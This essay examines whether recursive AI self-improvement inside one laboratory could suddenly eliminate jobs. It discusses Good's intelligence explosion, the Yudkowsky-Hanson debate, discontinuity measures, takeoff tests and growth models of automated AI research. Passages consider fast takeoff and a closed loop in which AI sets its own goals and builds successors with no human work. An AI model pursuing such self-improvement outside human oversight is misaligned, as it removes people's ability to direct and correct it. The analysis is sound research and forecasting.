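# Recursive Self-Improvement in AI and the Possibility of Sudden Job Loss

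## The claim in dispute and the ideas it rests on

Recursive self-improvement in AI is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. According to the Associated Press in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job by itself. By the broader definition, it began years ago, when programmers first used one generation of models to write code for the next. Full self-improvement, with no human work, does not exist yet. In August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

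If this feedback grows strong enough, AI progress might jump instead of climbing steadily. Some people fear that a jump inside one laboratory would put much of the workforce out of work at once. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton University team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, addressed that fear in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He told the researchers to take recursive self-improvement seriously and agreed that a laboratory could achieve it. But he denied that any milestone a company might reach in the lab "will suddenly put us all out of work".

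The claim is narrower than it may sound, because the words "suddenly" and "all" limit it. Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades and future jobs to look radically different from present ones. Heavy losses in a few occupations over five years would not refute him. He and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did. But he concedes that this holds only until some discontinuity, perhaps from recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. The history of electricity therefore cannot settle the matter without a further argument about what a sudden advance in the lab would leave unchanged.

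Others expect AI to replace most human work within a few years. Narayanan mentions the "permanent underclass" meme in Silicon Valley, where many have concluded that they should build wealth quickly before their skills become worthless. He sees a chain of assumptions behind this fear, in which a company achieves recursive self-improvement, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks or most paid ones) follows almost automatically, and superintelligence comes soon after. Narayanan calls this "a little bit silly". He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. His example is medicine, where clinical trials can need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, no matter how clever the drug's designer is. The example applies better to curing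 cancer than to bookkeeping or customer support, where nobody has to wait for a trial and most of the work already happens on a computer.

A company could use the phrase "achieve recursive self-improvement" to announce very different events. At one end, Narayanan says, a model might propose many small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work, as researchers have long done with automated tuning software. At the other end, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people in the worldwide research community.

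### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway self-improvement is much older than current AI. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He added a proviso, quoted by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that the machine must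 be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive in the twentieth century, and he was wrong about that, but his argument does not depend on the date.

A machine that can design better machines would not necessarily start an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable, the successor manages a 25% improvement, the next 12.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but capability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level. An explosion requires improvements to keep leading quickly to further improvements of similar or greater size, and Good gives no reason to expect that.

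In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the subject since the 2000s, used two ways of holding a bond to explain how an AI's self-improvement could differ from human research. Someone who spends the interest earns the same amount each year, so the total earned is y = mt, where m is the yearly return and t is time. If the interest is reinvested, the holding y follows dy/dt = my and grows as e^(mt). Yudkowsky likened human researchers improving computers to the first case, because the brains doing the work stay the same, and an AI that rewrites itself to the second. He argued that the AI's improvement should either fizzle out quickly or "go FOOM", his term for an explosion, because it would stay at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

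One commenter under the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation does not distinguish fast growth from slow. That is true of the equation. Compound growth at a fixed rate, like that of a bond paying 3%, has a fixed doubling time. For each round to come faster than the last, the returns have to rise as the AI improves. Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics could predict the path in numbers, and he kept to the qualitative forecast.

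Good also left open where an explosion would happen. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds a few deep insights to what everyone already knows and builds an AI that can reprogram itself and soon outstrips the rest of the world. Hanson replied that innovation rarely works this way, because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to make computer tools that would help it make better tools. The team showed the world the mouse and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced almost nobody. Hanson accepted that farming and industry had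 each sped up the world economy enormously, but he argued that the places that industrialised first did not take over the world because they needed everyone else's goods and could not keep their knowledge to themselves. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because his tools never improved the brains using them, and that the arrival of human intelligence was a better precedent. Hanson still gave the basement scenario a small chance and thought somebody should work on it.

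This debate bears directly on jobs. Hanson opened it with an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its self-improving tools private until its costs fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Workers elsewhere lose their jobs because their employers lose customers to a firm that needs hardly any staff, not because their employers decide to replace them. This is the most direct way AI development could lead to mass unemployment, but it requires one organisation to get far ahead and stay there. If several companies sell similar systems, people lose their jobs through many separate decisions by their employers.

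### Telling a jump from a faster climb

Arguments about "sudden" AI often go wrong by confusing discontinuity with acceleration. A discontinuity is a jump that delivers in one step progress that would have taken many years at the earlier pace. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the pace of progress, with or without a jump.

The research group AI Impacts gave the first of these a measure in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last substantially updated in 2020. The measure takes the progress made since the last data point, works out how many years that much progress would have needed at the earlier rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed:

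discontinuity = (new level − last level) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a sudden jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. In its example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year when a new invention took it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, but it took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

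Suppose a made-up score has risen by 10 points a year and stands at 100 in year 10. In one scenario, it jumps to 300 the next year and then returns to its old pace. In the other, it never jumps, but it gains 30 points a year from year 10 onward.

| Year | A jump, then the old pace | Triple the pace, no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 | 300 | 130 |
| 20 | 390 | 400 |
| 30 | 490 | 700 |

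The jump counts as a discontinuity of 19 years. The change of pace counts as only 2 years in year 11, well below the threshold, but by year 20 it has raised the score more than the jump has. Real technologies show both patterns, sometimes together. AI Impacts found that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. The air speed record rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until the Fairey Delta 2 flight of 1956, which was a 19-year jump, and by about 129 miles per hour a year afterwards.

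AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly jumped ahead of the earlier trend by more than a century's progress. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest, about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive, though it is less clear that they made explosives any more cost-effective.

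That contrast recurs across the collection. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 13 contained a jump of at least ten years. Of 6 trends closer to what the product was for, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, 2 contained such a jump, and neither had a large one. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it gives some reason to doubt that a leap on a technical measure will bring an equally large leap in what people get out of the technology, or in employment, which is a further step removed.

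AI Impacts judges in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that no argument it has seen justifies putting the chance of a large jump in AI much above the low base rate for all technologies, though it calls the question open. Its measure compares each advance with the earlier pace of progress, so a field that already moves fast needs a larger advance to qualify. A quantity that has doubled every year would need to grow about 2,000-fold in a single year to score a ten-year discontinuity. AI could fall far short of that and still greatly disrupt office work.

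Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* also makes the point that continuous change can be very fast, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the essay discusses, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Workers would probably not find that change gradual, even though his forecast contains no jump.

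### Slow takeoff, measured by world output

In this debate, "takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that does not require defining human-level AI. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) records it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The same goes for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on.

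Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be far faster than the Industrial Revolution. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of roughly 3% a year, while doubling in four years would take sustained growth of about 19% a year. Takeoff counts as slow as long as a period of very fast growth comes before an even faster one. AI Impacts checked estimates of past output and found only two apparent exceptions to this pattern. Both were thousands of years ago, and one, around the beginning of agriculture, rests on sparse records.

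Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it, and that the mediocre kind would already speed things up. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky rejected the test partly because output is a late and unreliable sign of what AI can do. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, so capability might advance quickly while the growth figures barely move. But for as long as such delays lasted, they would also protect drivers' jobs.

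*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses some arithmetic to show that a slow takeoff by Christiano's test can still feel abrupt. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for people, that human output stays near 100, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1, so the total nearly doubled over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the test counts this as a slow takeoff. Yet AI went from about 1% of human output to matching it in four years. The calculation assumes that people keep producing as before, so it can't be used to estimate how many would keep their jobs, and Christiano's test was meant only to measure output.

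### From the laboratory to the payroll

Nothing so far gets from a clever machine to a lost job. For one laboratory result to put large numbers of people out of work, four things have to happen:

1. AI has to make AI research much faster. Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development describes AI's share of the work. The resulting gain in speed is a separate quantity and could be much smaller.
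2. Faster research has to produce a milestone, some result after which AI can do things it could not do before. A steady acceleration might reach the same abilities with no such day to point to.
3. The milestone has to lead to AI that can do whole jobs. Skill at designing models does not guarantee the reliability, the access to a firm's systems or the unwritten knowledge that a particular job needs. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related point in *AGI is not a milestone*: what an AI system can do tells us little about its effects until we know the conditions in which people use it.
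4. Employers have to replace people with it. They could instead keep their staff and produce more, or take years to reorganise.

If these steps come one after another, their durations add up. Suppose the breakthrough takes a month, developing a dependable product takes another year, and reorganising firms takes ten more. Job losses would then be spread over about a decade, even if the breakthrough itself was dramatic. This is the core of Narayanan's argument, and he attributes most of the delay to the last step.

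These steps do not have to happen one after another, though. Firms that have already spent years rebuilding their work around weaker AI could switch to a much better model in weeks. More capable AI might also help with the rebuilding, by connecting software systems or writing down what experienced staff know. And a company like Hanson's UberTool would not need existing employers to do anything.

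## How AI could speed up its own development

A company builds a large language model by training a neural network on an enormous amount of text, then training it further on particular skills, such as writing software. Before committing months of computing time to a full-size model, researchers decide what to try, write the code, and test their ideas on small models. AI now does some of the work at every stage, but far more at some stages than at others.

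### What AI does at each stage

Programming has changed the most. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to the company's 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers there now spend much of their time describing tasks and checking results, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic has begun to automate the checking too, and estimates that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

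When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said the model had helped engineer itself. In the announcement, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), the company also reported that many of its researchers and engineers felt their jobs had changed fundamentally within two months.

AI also does well at experiments that have a clear score. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. These multiples depend on how slow the starting code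 is, so they do not mean that real training runs could go 52 times faster.

In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a research project run by AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. The agents had to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes this as one person in effect running a team of nine agents. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

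It is much less clear that AI can choose good research questions. Anthropic tested a small part of this skill on 129 moments from real work sessions, chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed its models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The test also didn't cover deciding which investigation is worth starting, which is harder than picking the next step of one.

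Major ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so they doubt that the choice of problem is what moves the field forward. If it were, automating everything else might change little. They may be right about the past few years, but that doesn't mean a laboratory could go on like this indefinitely without new ideas. They also concede that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

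Developers have also partly automated the production of training data. Models used to learn mostly from internet text and from examples written by experts. In mathematics and programming, developers now have a model attempt a problem many times, check the attempts automatically, and train the model on the outcomes. A practice environment might be software with a known bug and a set of tests that pass once the bug is fixed. AI could help design these environments too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI research suits this method because an agent can quickly test a change and see whether it helped. In biology, by contrast, the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

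The last kind of work concerns the hardware AI runs on. Kernels are small programs that control how a chip carries out its arithmetic, and a company can put a faster kernel to use almost at once. AI already helps to design chips too, but manufacturing a new chip and building data centres around it takes years. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, therefore treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. Most of the argument about a sudden break concerns software, because it is the only loop in which an improved AI can immediately start work on its successor.

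### Assistance, automation and a closed loop

When AI assists, a person does the job and uses AI for parts of it, as engineers did in 2023 when they pasted a chatbot's output into their programs. Once AI automates most tasks, people set the goals and judge the results. In a closed loop, AI also sets the goals and judges the results, and each system builds the next with no human work. Clark compares such a system to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head.

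At the leading laboratories, AI has moved well beyond assisting with programming, but less far beyond assisting with research as a whole. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues note that this share was 1% in March. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Clark expects AI to be able to design its own successor by December 2028.

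The last few tasks that people do matter far more than their share of the work suggests. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research instantly and people take as long as before over the rest. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times faster:

| Share of the work done instantly by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. A laboratory that automated its work at a steady pace could therefore see research speed up only a little for years and then enormously. In practice the increase would be less steep, because AI needs time and computing power to do its share and experiments take time whoever runs them.

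Even a closed loop need not lead to an intelligence explosion. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that only some positive feedback loops make growth accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes automatable AI research from "self-sustaining acceleration", and a laboratory could have either without the other. The paper calls AI research automatable when AI can do it as well as people at equal cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up even though the company adds no more people or computing power.

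### A model of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, *A* stands for the level of software, meaning algorithms and training methods. If *A* doubles, a company can train an equally good AI model with half the computing power. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means *A* doubled about every nine months.

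The model makes the growth rate of software depend on how many researchers work on it and how far it has already come:

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*L* is the amount of research labour, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up improvement. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they repeat one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time software doubles, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

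With a fixed number of human researchers, *L* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows. Companies can keep growth steady only by hiring more researchers. Studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors have found that steady progress requires ever more research effort.

A closed loop changes *L*. If better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then *L* doubles whenever *A* doubles. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

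growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ · *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β)

Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 17.0 |
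| Fifth | 6.9 | 12 | 24.0 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 12 | 57.1 |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

All three columns describe fully automated research in which every AI builds a better one. In the middle column, software improves at a fixed percentage rate, like the reinvested bond in Yudkowsky's comparison. In the right-hand column, progress never stops, but each improvement takes longer than the last, a possibility that Good's argument leaves out.

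The columns also differ little at first. After two doublings, the accelerating case is less than two months ahead of the steady one, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger effects in later rounds, and below 1 the effects die away. A laboratory could cross the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress very fast without crossing it.

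In the left-hand column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that, on paper, infinitely many fit into about 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of progress compressed into months or less, and they accept that physical and computational limits must eventually end any acceleration. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

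### A burst without an explosion

The threshold determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation. The speed of progress when automation arrives depends instead on how much research labour AI adds at that point.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure suggests that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands a leading company employs. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Their estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than current models do, and it doesn't address whether 20 million researchers could find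 enough useful things to do at once.

Suppose that automation multiplies the pace of research by only ten, and that λ is 1 and β is 1.25, so that progress slows afterwards. The next doubling of software efficiency then takes 1.2 months instead of 12, the one after that takes 1.4, and so on. Research falls back to its old pace only after about 13 doublings, which take roughly four and a half years and make software some 8,000 times more efficient. The loop never sustains itself in this example, yet the laboratory makes 13 years of progress in less than five. Whether AI progress could suddenly speed up therefore depends on the size of the initial speedup as well as on λ and β.

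The calculation leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas, which would not grow tenfold just because the number of researchers did.

### Estimates for fully automated research

Researchers usually combine λ and β into one number, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates under full automation if *r* is above 1. When software improves at a steady rate, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour, so researchers can estimate it from historical data without waiting for a closed loop.

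Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research in 2025. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, rely on these results. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas the data are also compatible with slowing progress.

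Across the three areas, λ averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks.

That is an extreme acceleration, but for most of the 17 months the laboratory would not be far ahead of the old trend. By the end, software would have doubled about nine times, which would otherwise have taken about 40 months, so the laboratory would be roughly two years ahead. Nearly all of the extreme growth comes late, with the equation reaching infinity within another two months. Real software cannot improve infinitely, so the equation's last weeks are not realistic, and the outcome would depend on whatever limit slows progress.

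The average λ of 1.40 is also surprising. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each newcomer made the others more productive, whereas economists usually worry that newcomers duplicate work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would slow very slightly with each doubling. Ho and Whitfill estimated the two numbers together from the same data, so one cannot really change one and keep the other. Still, small errors in either could turn acceleration into a slowdown.

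Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which may miss contributors from neighbouring fields or include people who contributed little. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, and some software improvements may have worked only because companies trained larger models. In that case, *r* would be lower if computing power stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. Economists have tested the equation on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, but nobody knows whether it holds for software that doubles every few weeks.

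Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guessed that full automation had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. They ran a simulation many times, drawing a value for each uncertain quantity from a range. In the discussion under the paper, Davidson agreed that the range for how far software could improve before reaching its limits should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. Ten years of progress in one year would be a discontinuity of nine years on AI Impacts' measure, just short of what that group calls moderate. It could still be very disruptive.

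In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also consider two kinds of feedback beyond a laboratory's own software: research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation they describe as simple, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The result shows how strong the combined feedback could be under the paper's assumptions. Such growth would take more than a laboratory breakthrough, because part of the feedback depends on sales and investment in the rest of the economy.

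### Estimates for AI as it is now

These figures assume that AI does all the research. In a paper published in July and revised in September, Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists asked instead whether the partial feedback present in 2026 was already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They broke the loop into three links.

1. **From research effort to software.** Software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1.
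2. **From software to capability.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 40 tests. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. **From capability back to research effort.** This is the link they know least about, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

With a return of 1, the loop sustains an acceleration only if doubling software more than doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, this means each point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive than the older one did.

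The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies could not yet show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of software raises research effort by about 48%, roughly half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, which would make the true figure even lower.

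This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, which is uncertain. The paper lists estimates from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on model size and on how much of the training process they cover, and the calculation uses threefold. A slower pace would raise the threshold. But if software improved tenfold a year while research inputs tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the same 9% would be enough. Research inputs may have grown faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

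The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the first model that can do a job unaided may add more than any earlier model. In a note on the paper for the AI evaluation group METR, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

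Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI agents. So far they have released only some of these figures. An OpenAI chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Without figures for salaries and experiments, outsiders cannot work out how much of OpenAI's research effort now comes from AI.

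### What a single measure of software leaves out

In the growth model, better software has the same effect as more researchers. That is reasonable when the software makes the same AI cheaper to run, because the company can then run more copies, but it is harder to defend when the software makes the AI cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of computing power buys on those tasks.

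The standard model overstates the feedback if AI cannot do some essential task, because even a thousand more copies of it will not help much. It understates the feedback if a new AI system can do that task for the first time, because that system may add more than any number of copies of the old one. If capability drives the loop, progress could also be more uneven, with long periods of modest gains and faster gains whenever AI masters a task that had been holding up the rest of the work.

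Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Progress would be fast for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

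A spurt could also be limited to the skills that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to keep running, and they think an acceleration in these is more likely in the near term. It would probably show up first in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly, so programmers could feel its effects well before people whose work is harder to score. A narrow system might also discover a method that lets AI learn new tasks from very few examples, and the gains could then spread quickly to other kinds of work.

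## What could slow self-improvement

An AI researcher with a promising idea still has to train a model to find out whether it works. The growth model described so far counts only labour, so a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers gets a thousand times as much research input, even if it can't run any additional experiments. Once the model includes experiments, progress can slow down under the same numbers that previously produced an explosion.

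Some obstacles limit how fast research can go, however many AI researchers a company runs, while others only delay the acceleration. A low limit would do far more to prevent sudden job losses than a delay of a few months.

### Experiments need computing power

Economists often combine two inputs by raising each to a power and multiplying the results:

research input = *L*^α · *C*^(1−α)

*L* is research labour, as before. *C* is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The exponent α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much labour counts relative to compute. If α is 0.5, doubling both inputs doubles research input, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 41%. Putting this in place of *L* in the growth equation gives

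growth rate of *A* = *k* · (*L*^α · *C*^(1−α))^λ · *A*^(−β)

In a closed loop, *L* rises in step with the level of software, *A*, but *C* stays the same unless the company gets more chips. With *C* fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(αλ − β), so progress accelerates only if αλ exceeds β. The table adds fixed compute to the accelerating example from the previous section, where λ is 1 and β is 0.8.

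| | Labour only (α = 1) | Labour and fixed compute (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of software | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 78.0 |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 30.3 years |

Company accounts give a rough idea of α, because a company that spends well divides its money between inputs according to how much each contributes. In a forum comment, Whitfill cites a news report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would put α at about 0.41. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a central value of about a third. Multiplying its estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, by a third brings all the central estimates below the threshold of 1.

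Researchers who think an explosion is likely also expect fixed hardware to slow progress considerably. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lowers its best guess for *r* from a range of about 1 to 4 to about 0.5 to 2 when hardware stays fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that experiment compute alone drives software progress, an assumption that rules out a software-only explosion.

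In reality, companies keep buying chips. If experiment compute doubled every year in the example above, software would settle into doubling about every seven months. That is faster than at the start, but the pace would depend on how fast the supply of chips grew, and it would stop rising unless that growth sped up.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Multiplying the inputs assumes that extra labour always helps, however little compute there is to go with it. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ% more compute per worker. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. The formula above has σ = 1.

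*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the conditions for accelerating progress depend on σ. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for compute, and progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, as in the model without experiments. If σ is 1, progress accelerates only if αλ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research input, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

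The next table shows how much faster research would go with compute fixed, equal weights on the two inputs and λ equal to 1.

| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 266 times | no ceiling |

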